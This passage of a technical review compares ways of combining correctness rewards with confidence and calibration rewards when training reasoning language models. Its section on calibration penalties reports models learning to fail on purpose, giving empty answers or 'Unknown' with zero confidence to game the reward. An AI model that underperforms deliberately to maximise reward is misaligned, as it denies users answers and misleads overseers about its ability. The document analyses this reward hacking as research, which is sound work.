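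The votes that survive CARE's filter help, since removing them lowered accuracy on all the Qwen models. But they can't be the main source of its gains. On a set of logic puzzles, CARE trained the smallest model without any vote rewards, so the whole gain there came from choosing which puzzles to label. The model scored 21.0%, compared with 20.9% when every puzzle was labelled and 6.4% with random labels plus votes.

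CARE's 20% label budget applies to each batch, and the mathematics runs made two passes through 17,398 problems. If CARE chose different problems on the second pass, it would have used labels for up to 40% of the problems. The experiments already had every answer on file, so labels were available immediately. With human annotators, training would have to pause at every batch.

### Confidence first, correctness afterwards

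A designer can also divide the rewards over time. Since confidence training tends to help early and harm later, it could serve as a warm-up before correctness training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* reports a test of this. The experiment took checkpoints from the runs on confidence rewards and trained each for another 40 steps on correctness. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, in per cent, compared with 15.4% for correctness training from scratch:

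| Reward in the first stage | Switch at step 50 | Switch at step 80 | Switch at step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| Token entropy | 15.1 | – | 14.8 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 14.6 | – | 14.2 |

The earlier switch also worked better with average log-probability. None of the warm-ups beat correctness training from scratch, and switching late from self-certainty lost 3.4 points, or nine to ten of the benchmark's 279 problems.

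The paper attributes the poor recovery to the collapse already under way in the late checkpoints. By step 105, the model in the self-certainty run was writing very short answers, and its trajectory entropy had fallen to 0.14. GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that appears in its samples. If the chance of a long, careful solution has dropped to one in a thousand, a group of sixteen rollouts will contain one only 1.6% of the time. Most groups will consist of nearly identical answers with the same reward, so they will produce no update.

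This can't be the whole explanation, because the other two late checkpoints had equally low entropy, about 0.13, and recovered much better. Self-certainty may do more lasting damage because it rewards the model for making unlikely tokens even less likely, including the ones that would start a second attempt, but nobody has tested this. The runs from those two checkpoints were also still improving when they ended, so 40 steps may have been too few to show a full recovery.

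A warm-up that adds no accuracy can still reduce the number of tests needed. Each step used 64 problems. The run that switched at step 50 used 40 steps of correctness training, which require tests for 2,560 problems, while the run from scratch had used 6,400 problems by step 100. The warm-up could therefore save a developer from writing tests for up to 3,840 problems. It saves little compute, because the model still has to generate every rollout. The saving in tests is real only if 40 steps of correctness training from scratch would have scored clearly below 15.1%, which this comparison doesn't establish.

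A confidence warm-up may help a weak base model more. The model in this experiment had already learned to reason from a stronger model, so it had little to gain from better formatting. A base model that fails most problems gets no update from the correctness reward on many of them, and the confidence reward could help it during that phase. Training should then switch to the correctness reward as soon as answers start to get shorter without the problems getting easier.

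### HyTuning: self-certainty alongside worked solutions

Sometimes the labelled data consist of complete solutions. In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) use such data in HyTuning, a method meant for fields such as cybersecurity and finance where expert solutions are scarce. HyTuning rewards the model's own rollouts for self-certainty. Its external signal comes from reasoning distillation, in which the model learns to imitate stored, verified solutions token by token, rather than from reinforcement learning on correctness. No rollout therefore gets both signals.

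HyTuning sets the balance separately for each rollout. It measures how likely the model thinks its final answer is after each reasoning step, and averages the increases in log-probability, counting any decrease as zero. This average, the progressive reasoning gain $P$, becomes a weight:

$$w = \alpha\,(1 - e^{-\tau P})$$

where $\alpha$ caps the weight and $\tau$ controls how fast it rises. Self-certainty training gets the weight $w$ and imitation gets $1 - w$. If the answer's log-probability goes from −3 to −2, −2.5 and −1, the increases are 1, 0 and 1.5, so $P$ is 0.83. With $\alpha$ and $\tau$ both at 1, self-certainty would get 57% of the weight.

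Because decreases count as zero, a rollout that fluctuates can score higher than one that improves steadily. Going from −3 to −1, back to −3 and up to −1 again gives 1.33, while rising evenly from −3 to −1 in three steps gives 0.67. Ma and colleagues treat the measure only as a warning sign. In their human evaluation, poorly supported reasoning was concentrated among low scores, but high scores did not reliably indicate good reasoning.

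The weight also applies only to problems with a stored solution and a small share of unlabelled problems, which get dummy targets for regularisation. The model trains on self-certainty alone for all other unlabelled problems, so the safeguard is missing where confidence is most likely to mislead.

With partial supervision, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with HyTuning averaged 54.1% across three cybersecurity benchmarks and one general benchmark. The same model averaged 49.4% with self-certainty alone, 49.2% with correctness training and 47.8% with imitation alone. HyTuning's advantage disappeared with full supervision, where it scored 56.7% and correctness training scored 57.0%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of using both kinds of data.

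### Choosing an arrangement for a given number of labels

If every problem has a label, dividing the rewards between problems is pointless. If only some do, the first run should train on the labelled problems alone for several passes. GeoMin's ablation and the RLAVR experiments both showed that this can work better than adding unlabelled problems rewarded by unfiltered votes, and it uses less compute.

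Whether to add unlabelled problems depends on how many there are. Yang and colleagues trained TraPO on pools of different sizes, with the following mathematics scores:

| Problems in total | 12.5% labelled | 25% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 39.1 |
| 2,000 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 41.5 |
| 4,000 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| 16,000 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 45.9 |

Along each diagonal, the number of labels stays fixed while the pool of problems grows. With 500 labels, accuracy is 39.1% for a pool of 1,000 problems, 41.0% for 2,000 and 41.7% for 4,000. With 2,000 labels, growing the pool from 4,000 to 16,000 problems adds only 0.3 points. In the pool of 1,000, the number of labels hardly matters, and using 125 labels did as well as labelling all 1,000 problems, which gave 39.4%. At that size, most of the improvement probably comes from the model learning to present its answers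 properly.

A designer with a few hundred labels and several thousand unlabelled problems has the most to gain from filtered votes, perhaps two or three points. GeoMin's filter has the better record so far, and GeoMin reached 44.2% with 1% of its problems labelled. It would be sensible to hold back about a hundred labels to check the filter. If 90% of the votes it keeps on those problems are right, the margin of error is about six points. If accuracy is much lower than 90%, or falls during training, it would be better to stop using the votes.

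If the labeling budget is still unspent, it helps to choose which problems to label. CARE does this during training, which suits labels that arrive fairly quickly, such as those from an automatic solver, even a slow one. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose the problems before training, which suits human annotators. Its system ranks the problems by the model's uncertainty and requests labels for a small sample spread across the ranking. It then uses the results to decide which problems to drop, which to train on with an internal reward and which to send to the annotators. The system can also run TraPO, GeoMin and Intuitor with shared settings, so a designer can compare them on one model before spending the rest of the budget.

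## Rewarding accurate confidence instead of high confidence

Most of the confidence rewards described so far increase with the model's confidence, which can rise without the model solving anything. ConfClip also penalises confidence in wrong answers, but it still favours extremes. The model maximises its reward by being as confident as possible if it is right more than half the time, and as unconfident as possible otherwise. With a calibration reward, a model that is right 70% of the time gets the highest reward by reporting a confidence of 0.7. The model usually writes this confidence as a number after its answer, and the reward compares this internal estimate with an external checker's verdict.

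### Proper scoring rules and RLCR

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence $q$ and an outcome $a$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) into a penalty. The rule is proper if a model that is right with probability $p$ gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting $q = p$. The best-known example is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when the reported confidence $q$ equals $p$. The second term doesn't depend on the report and is largest when $p$ is one half. The absolute error, $|q-a|$, isn't proper, because exaggerating confidence can lower its expected value. At $p = 0.7$, the expected value is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

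Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from the correctness reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The expected reward is $p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$. It is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still gains by being right more often. RLCR also meets the ordering condition for every stated confidence, because right answers always earn at least 0 and wrong answers at most 0.

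The incentive to be right is weaker on hard problems, though. At confidence $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. This difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.1 at 0.05, whereas with a plain correctness reward it is always 1. A model that has learned to assign low confidence on a hard problem therefore gets little extra reward when it occasionally answers correctly.

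Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with 32 rollouts per problem. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of these questions, the researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would meet questions it couldn't reliably answer. The other set had 15,000 math problems. The researchers measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of answers in the band. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

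| Training | Accuracy, trained subject (%) | ECE, trained subject | Accuracy, other subjects (%) | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness plus classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correctness plus classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.33 |
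| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

After training on HotpotQA with a correctness reward, the model gave almost every answer a confidence above 0.9, and these scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A separate classifier, trained afterwards to predict whether an answer is right, came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and matched it on mathematics. However, it requires a second model of the same size, and its calibration generalized less well to other subjects.

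RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a confidence score. The reward improved calibration more than this analysis did. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write the analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09.

### When it pays to be wrong on purpose

RLCR gives the two parts of its reward equal weight. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, an honest model's expected reward is

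$$p - \lambda\,p(1-p)$$

A model can always get exactly 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The table shows what honest effort earns by comparison:

| Chance of being right | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.010 | −0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.063 | −0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.656 | 0.563 | 0.375 |

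With $\lambda = 2$, a model with a one-in-four chance of solving a problem gets an average reward of $-0.125$ if it tries, but 0 if it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0. In general, trying gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of success $p$ is above $1 - 1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the model therefore maximizes its reward on some problems by failing deliberately. The ordering condition also fails when $\lambda$ is above 1, because a right answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets $1 - \lambda$, which is less than the 0 that a wrong answer gets with the same confidence.

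When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and trained it further on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect. When they applied the penalty only to the tokens of the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, named the problem confidence reward hacking and worked out which rewards avoid it. They let a right answer with confidence $c$ earn any amount $f(c)$ and a wrong one any amount $g(c)$, provided both functions are smooth. Honest reporting and best effort are then both optimal, though possibly tied with other strategies, exactly when

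$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} = h(c) \le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+) \ge g(0^+)$$

Here $0^+$ means the limit as confidence approaches 0. If $h$ is strictly negative, there are no ties.

The proof starts from the expected reward, $E(c,p) = p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. For honesty to be optimal, the slope of $E$ in $c$ must be zero at $c = p$ for every $p$, which gives the equation for $h$. At any other confidence the slope is $(c-p)\,h(c)$. Since $h \le 0$, the expected reward never falls as $c$ rises towards $p$ and never rises as $c$ increases past $p$. An honest model's expected reward, $E(c,c)$, has slope $f(c) - g(c)$, because the other terms cancel. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, this slope is smallest near zero confidence, so checking it there is enough.

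For the weighted Brier penalty, $h = -2\lambda$, $f(0) = 1 - \lambda$ and $g(0) = 0$, so the limit is again 1. The logarithmic score, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is also proper. However, it fails the last condition at every weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. Combining a small weight with a floor on the confidence lets it meet the condition. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, about 0.19, the condition holds for every confidence above 1/203.

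Tan and colleagues connect these conditions to a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Suppose the model states one confidence, and the scorer averages its result over many values of $t$, counting it as having answered only where $t$ is below that confidence. Stating a confidence that differs from the real chance of being right can then only lower the expected score, because the model answers when it should decline or declines when it should answer. RLCR's reward is this average with weight $2(1-t)$ on each value of $t$.

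They tested the theory by training several models, including the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruction model. The table shows some of its accuracies, in per cent, with problems grouped by difficulty:

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 32.3 | 39.4 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
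| Correctness − Brier, $\lambda = 1$ | 31.2 | 38.0 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness − Brier, $\lambda = 2$ | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness − log, $\lambda = 1$ | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness − log, $\lambda = 0.19$ | 31.4 | 40.6 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7 | 22.6 | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 |

Doubling the Brier weight reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath. On HotpotQA-Modified, which has relevant paragraphs missing, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer that response when the relevant paragraphs are missing, but the checker counts it as wrong, and the model also stopped answering questions it could have answered. Tan and colleagues warn that average accuracy can hide this, because gains on easy problems may offset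 deliberate failures on hard ones.

Models don't always fail deliberately when the reward gives them an incentive to. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right about a third of the time, well below the break-even point of 50% for $\lambda = 2$, yet accuracy hardly changed. Most of the other BigMath problems were easy enough that trying to answer correctly earned more reward than failing, which may have kept the model trying on all of them. Damani and colleagues also found no collapse when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. But on a toy task designed to be very uncertain, the same reward made the model give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time.

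The last row shows that meeting the conditions isn't enough either. The hybrid gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It meets every condition, yet accuracy on medium DeepMath problems fell from 39.4% to 22.6%, probably because the incentive is too weak. For a model that correctly reports a 10% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.005 under the hybrid, 0.01 under RLCR and 0.1 under correctness alone. The theorem guarantees that higher accuracy never reduces the reward, but it doesn't cover how fast a model learns when the reward hardly changes.

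### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Three papers from 2026 retrained RLCR as a baseline and reached different conclusions about its cost. In March, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argued that accuracy and calibration push an overconfident model in opposite directions. In April, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, varied the weight on the Brier penalty and found that it moved the model along a trade-off, without consistently improving both measures. In September, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reported that another design improved both. Their methods are called DCPO, RLCM and CREDO, respectively. The table compares correctness training with RLCR in each set of experiments:

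| Experiments | Accuracy, correctness (%) | Accuracy, RLCR (%) | ECE, correctness | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RLCR, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Original RLCR, mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| DCPO, mathematics | 57.4 | 56.5 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| DCPO, code | 51.4 | 48.2 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| RLCM, mathematics | 62.1 | 61.0 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| CREDO, mathematics | 70.6 | 68.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
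| CREDO, code | 58.1 | 55.3 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

RLCR was less accurate in all seven comparisons, by between 0.2 and 3.2 points. Several of these gaps could be due to chance, but the fact that all seven are in the same direction suggests that RLCR does reduce accuracy slightly. Calibration improved in six of the seven. The seventh isn't a fair comparison because Wang and colleagues measured the correctness-trained model's confidence with a separately trained probe, but used the number RLCR wrote as its confidence.

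Just asking a model to state its confidence can also lower its accuracy. In the DCPO experiments on mathematics, the correctness-trained model scored 60.4% when its confidence came from token probabilities and 57.4% when it had to state its confidence. This 3-point difference is larger than the 0.9-point difference between correctness training and RLCR.

RLCR lost accuracy mainly on hard problems, where its incentive is weakest. In the DCPO experiments, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024 but rose from 88.0% to 90.2% on the easier MATH-500. In the CREDO experiments, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 38.2% on AIME 2025 but only from 93.9% to 93.2% on MATH-500.

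GRPO's division by the standard deviation could add to the problem. Suppose four answers are all wrong, three with a stated confidence of 0.05 and one with 0.10. Their RLCR rewards are −0.0025 three times and −0.01. The division turns these into advantages of 0.58 and −1.73, so the update strengthens the reasoning in three wrong answers because their stated confidence was just 0.05 lower. Damani and colleagues left the division out. Ma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues describe GRPO with the division, and if they kept it for their RLCR baselines, this may partly explain why some of their losses were larger.

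### The argument for a gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They compare the direction in parameter space that raises accuracy with the one that reduces calibration error. Let $c$ be the model's average confidence on a problem and $r$ its accuracy, and suppose the model is overconfident, so $c > r$. To lower $c$, training must make the more confident answers less likely. If right answers tend to be the more confident ones, this also lowers accuracy. In the proof, the two directions have a negative inner product, which means they conflict.

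However, the proof treats $r$ as a fixed target when it computes how to reduce the calibration error. An overconfident model can also close the gap by becoming more accurate. If the calibration error is $(c-r)^2$ and both $c$ and $r$ can change, the inner product becomes

$$2\,(c-r)\;r(1-r)\;(1-d)$$

where $d$ is the average confidence of right answers minus that of wrong ones. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so $d$ can't exceed 1, and the expression is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict therefore depends on holding the accuracy target fixed, which RLCR doesn't do.

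RLCR has a different and milder conflict. Its penalty is $(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $q^2$ for a wrong one, so it is smaller for right answers when the stated confidence $q$ is above one half and smaller for wrong ones when $q$ is below. If a model starts out overconfident, both parts of the reward initially encourage right answers. They conflict later, on problems where the model has learned to report low confidence. If $\lambda$ is at most 1, the penalty can weaken the incentive to be right but can't reverse it.

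### DCPO and RLCM

DCPO avoids the interference by giving different tokens different advantages. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens get one based only on calibration. Any reward for stating low confidence therefore isn't credited to the reasoning before it. The two parts still share the model's parameters, so the separation isn't complete.

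DCPO compares each stated confidence with a mix of the answer's own correctness and the share of correct answers in its group. The group's share is less noisy than a single answer's score of 0 or 1, but it is the same for every answer to a problem, so it can't be used to train the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B trained with both targets averaged 60.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.128. ECE rose to 0.209 with the group's share alone, and accuracy fell to 58.7% with individual correctness alone. Accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258 without separate advantages.

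The confidence reward is the negative absolute difference between the model's reported confidence and the target, and Tan and colleagues point out that this isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a problem, can't tell which of its answers are right, and the two targets have equal weight. The combined target is then 0.65 for a right answer and 0.15 for a wrong one. Because 70% of its answers are wrong, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.15, half the true probability. If the reward used the squared difference instead, the best report would be 0.30.

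When Fan and colleagues reran DCPO with three random seeds, its calibration also replicated poorly. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.217, slightly worse than the 0.199 from correctness training, although its accuracy was 1.6 points higher.

During reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' method, RLCM, rewards higher confidence at promising points in a model's reasoning than at unpromising ones, rather than trying to match exact probabilities. It stops the model at several points, makes it answer several times from each, and records how often it is right. A small network, the probe, predicts this share from the model's hidden state. A point counts as promising if at least half the answers from it were right. The extra reward is the probe's average confidence at promising points minus its average at the others. If the probe gives 0.6 and 0.9 at two promising points and 0.3 at an unpromising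 one, the extra reward is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

This reward favours a wide gap even where the true probabilities are close. The calibration comes from the probe, which learns through cross-entropy, a form of the logarithmic score. The probe doesn't pass its gradients back to the model. If every stopping point is promising, the second average counts as 0 and the reward favours high confidence alone, so easy problems again carry the usual risks of rewarding confidence.

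On five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM reached 61.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.091. Correctness training, with the same kind of probe, reached 62.1% accuracy with an ECE of 0.130. RLCM's clearest gains were on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.2% and ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.061. RLCM requires many extra forced answers for every rollout.

### CREDO's joint gains

When a model writes its confidence as text, training can only reward or penalise the number it happened to sample. Fan and colleagues also found that models used very few distinct numbers. CREDO reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and reads the confidence directly from their probabilities:

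$$c = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{high})}{\pi_\theta(\text{high}) + \pi_\theta(\text{low})}$$

This value varies smoothly with the parameters, so the gradient of a squared error can pass through it. The error is measured against a mixture like DCPO's. Intuitor collapsed when Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty directly as a loss, but CREDO's loss has an external target, so the model can't reduce it just by becoming more confident about everything.

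CREDO also uses confidence to decide how much each answer matters for learning. It multiplies the correctness advantage of an answer by

$$w_i = 1 + \kappa\,\big(|a_i - c_i| - \text{group mean of } |a - c|\big)$$

so a surprising success or a confident mistake counts for more. This is an unusually safe way to combine the two signals, because a positive weight can't change the sign of an advantage, and it does nothing when the advantage is zero.

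Over three seeds with Qwen3-8B, CREDO averaged 75.2% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 70.6% for correctness training, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.199 to 0.103. On code, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 60.0% and ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.064. CREDO's results were the best of the calibration methods compared.

The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in calibration. In a single run on mathematics with $\kappa = 0$, which removes the weighting, accuracy was 72.1%, close to the 71.7% from correctness training with the same seed, and ECE was still low at 0.122. The calibration loss alone therefore had little effect on accuracy. The weighting accounts for nearly all of the gain, even though it can change an advantage by at most a quarter at $\kappa = 0.25$, the setting used for mathematics.

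The results also depend on $\alpha$, the weight on the calibration loss. These are single runs with the weighting switched on:

| $\alpha$ | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Mathematics ECE | Code accuracy (%) | Code ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6 | 0.241 | 61.1 | 0.172 |
| 0.01 | 71.5 | 0.123 | 58.1 | 0.044 |
| 0.03 (default) | 75.3 | 0.094 | 61.4 | 0.052 |
| 0.05 | 70.8 | 0.103 | 58.3 | 0.042 |
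| 0.10 | 71.6 | 0.089 | 57.7 | 0.042 |

Every positive value gave good calibration, but only the default clearly beat correctness training on accuracy in mathematics. The other two seeds confirm the result at that value but don't explain why accuracy drops by about four points on either side of it. If Fan and colleagues chose the default because of its scores on these benchmarks, the reported gain will be somewhat too high.

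A simpler method was almost as well calibrated as CREDO. Fan and colleagues trained a model on correctness alone and added a small output layer that learned to predict whether each answer was right. In mathematics, this model had an ECE of 0.106 and an accuracy of only 70.2%, while CREDO's ECE with the same seed was 0.094. A designer who mainly wants trustworthy confidence can therefore leave the correctness reward alone and train the confidence estimate separately. If confidence has to be part of the reward, using a Brier weight of at most 1 and applying it only to the confidence tokens avoids the known ways that rewarding confidence can reduce accuracy.

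### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

A model's probabilities can also serve as a reward without the model having to state its confidence. After the model writes its reasoning $z$, the trainer computes the probability $s = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)$ that the model would give the reference answer $a^*$ to problem $q$. The reward is either $s$ or $\log s$. Both still require a labeled answer for every problem, but they don't require a program that judges whether two answers are equivalent.

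If there is only one way to write the answer, the average of $s$ over all reasoning equals the model's accuracy. Rewarding $s$ therefore has the same goal as rewarding correctness, but removes the randomness of sampling the final answer. Rewarding $\log s$ applies the logarithmic scoring rule to the model's distribution over answers, which favours calibrated probabilities. Suppose the model can't tell apart the problems in a set where the answer is "yes" for 70% and "no" for the rest. The average of $s$ is highest if the model always says "yes" with probability 1, whereas the average of $\log s$ is highest if it says "yes" with probability 0.7.

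The logarithmic score caused collapses when it was applied to a stated confidence, because the model could choose an answer that was sure to be wrong and predict its failure perfectly. The model can't do this when the trainer fixes the reference answer in advance, because it can then raise the reward only by making that answer more likely. ISPO's measure $D$ uses a similar probability, but for the model's own answer, so the checker must determine whether a higher value is good.

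This reward also provides an update when every sampled answer is wrong. Suppose four rollouts end in wrong answers, but their reasoning gave the right answer probabilities $s$ of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008. A checker scores all four 0. With $\log s$, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the update strengthens the reasoning that made the right answer more likely. With $s$, the advantages are −1.03, −0.65, 0.09 and 1.59. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, updates based on $s$ almost vanish in such a group, while those based on $\log s$ stay large.

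The direction of these updates is more reliable than with self-certainty or entropy, because they are based on the answer key. They can still mislead the model. If the reference answer is "1/2", a rollout that leads the model towards "0.5" gets almost no credit. Long answers make this worse, because $s$, like any raw sequence probability, shrinks with length. The reward can also favour reasoning that only mentions the right number, because repeating a number from the text is easier for a model than deriving it.

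## Judging whether a combination has helped

A model trained with both correctness and confidence rewards usually scores higher than it did before training. This is weak evidence that the combination helped, because the correctness reward alone also raises the score, and so can extra training, a different prompt or, in some models, random rewards. Showing that the combination helped requires comparison runs that rule out these other explanations.

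### A small trial and its controls

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues report a direct test of mixing the two rewards. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH with the average of two advantages, one from correctness and one from self-certainty. They also tried a pass with self-certainty followed by a pass with correctness. Scores in per cent:

| Reward in training | Passes through MATH | GSM8K | MATH500 |
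|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 1 | 79.2 | 61.2 |
| Correctness | 1 | 83.6 | 63.6 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 81.7 | 63.2 |
| Correctness | 2 | 83.4 | 64.4 |
| Self-certainty, then correctness | 2 | 83.8 | 67.2 |

(The paper's main results give 82.6% on GSM8K for the one-pass correctness run, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

The averaged run beat the untrained model by nearly nine points on MATH500 but did slightly worse than the run trained on correctness alone on both tests. The equal weights may explain this, since with seven rollouts per problem they don't guarantee that right answers score higher than wrong ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this weighting than against combining the rewards in general.

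The two-stage run looks better. It beat one pass of correctness training by 3.6 points on MATH500, but it also had twice the training. Its lead over two passes of correctness training is 2.8 points on MATH500, or 14 problems out of 500, and 0.4 points on GSM8K. Other kinds of extra training also helped this model. With self-certainty alone, it reached 64.4% when given twice as many rollouts, and also when trained on programming problems before MATH. The two-stage result is still higher than any of these, but it comes from a single run. A warm-up that rewarded only format would show whether confidence mattered, or whether the model only needed to learn to present its answers before correctness training began.

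A full set of comparisons would look like this:

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with a good prompt and lenient marking | Training only taught the answer format |
| Correctness alone, with equal compute | Correctness or extra training produced the gain |
| Confidence alone | The correctness reward added nothing |
| Correctness plus shuffled confidence scores | Any noise of the same size would have worked |
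| Several random seeds | Chance |
| A second model family | A peculiarity of one model's earlier training |
| All runs continued past the early peak | The gain is temporary |

To shuffle the scores, the trainer gives each rollout the confidence score of another rollout in its group, chosen at random. Shuffling preserves the spread of the scores, and therefore their share of the update, but removes any relation between the scores and the answers. This is a closer control than a purely random reward, which would also remove the correctness signal.

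Equal compute should mean equal numbers of generated tokens as well as equal numbers of updates, because a reward that shortens answers reduces the compute each update needs. Training "past the early peak" means continuing at least until the confidence-only run in the same set-up has clearly declined.

### Two baselines 24 points apart

The untrained model's score is easy to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that the untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scores 54.4% on MATH500, while Zhang and colleagues, in the ConfClip paper, report 30.24% for the same model on MATH. This 24-point gap is 19 times ConfClip's gain of 1.27 points over correctness training.

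The choice of test set explains little of the difference. MATH500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH's 5,000 test problems. ConfClip must have used a different set, because its score of 63.07% isn't a multiple of 0.2%, as every score is with one answer to each of 500 problems. But the score on a random sample of 500 would usually be within about four points of the score on the full set. The two papers' scores after correctness training are also close, at 63.6% and 63.07%. Both papers used the same training problems, batch size and number of rollouts, so the two test sets are probably about equally hard.

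That leaves the prompt and the way the marking program extracts the final answer. Zhao and colleagues' prompt tells the model to put its answer in a box and stop there. Zhang and colleagues used their training prompt, which they don't print. On GSM8K, the two papers report similar scores for the untrained model, 67.3% and 68.16%. GSM8K's answers are plain numbers, which a program can find in almost any text, but MATH's answers include fractions and formulas, which the program may recognise only in a box. This suggests that the marking program in the ConfClip experiments extracted answers strictly.

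At 7 billion parameters, however, ConfClip's score before training is 31 points lower than Zhao and colleagues' on MATH but 16 points higher on GSM8K, so neither set-up is consistently stricter. Determining how much of the gap comes from the prompt and how much from answer extraction would require the models' outputs.

*No Free Lunch* has a direct measurement of the effect of format. Zhang and colleagues counted right answers from the same 3-billion-parameter model on MATH500, with and without the required format, as training on confidence went on:

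| Updates | Right, in the right format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper prints 235 as the last total, but the other columns show that this is the number of wrong answers.)

After 20 updates, strict marking would show a gain of 28 problems, but counting all the right answers shows no gain. After 40, strict marking would show almost no change, but counting all the right answers shows a loss of 30. Marking every checkpoint both ways takes almost no extra work and separates the two effects.

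Changing the format moved the untrained model's score by six points here. ConfClip's 30% is only about half the score measured here, so its prompt or answer extraction must have suited the untrained model much worse. The 34-point rise over the untrained model is therefore mostly not new mathematical ability. This doesn't invalidate ConfClip's 1.27-point gain, since both trained models were tested the same way.

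A gain of 1.27 points also needs repeated runs to support it. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, each method needs about five runs for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error.

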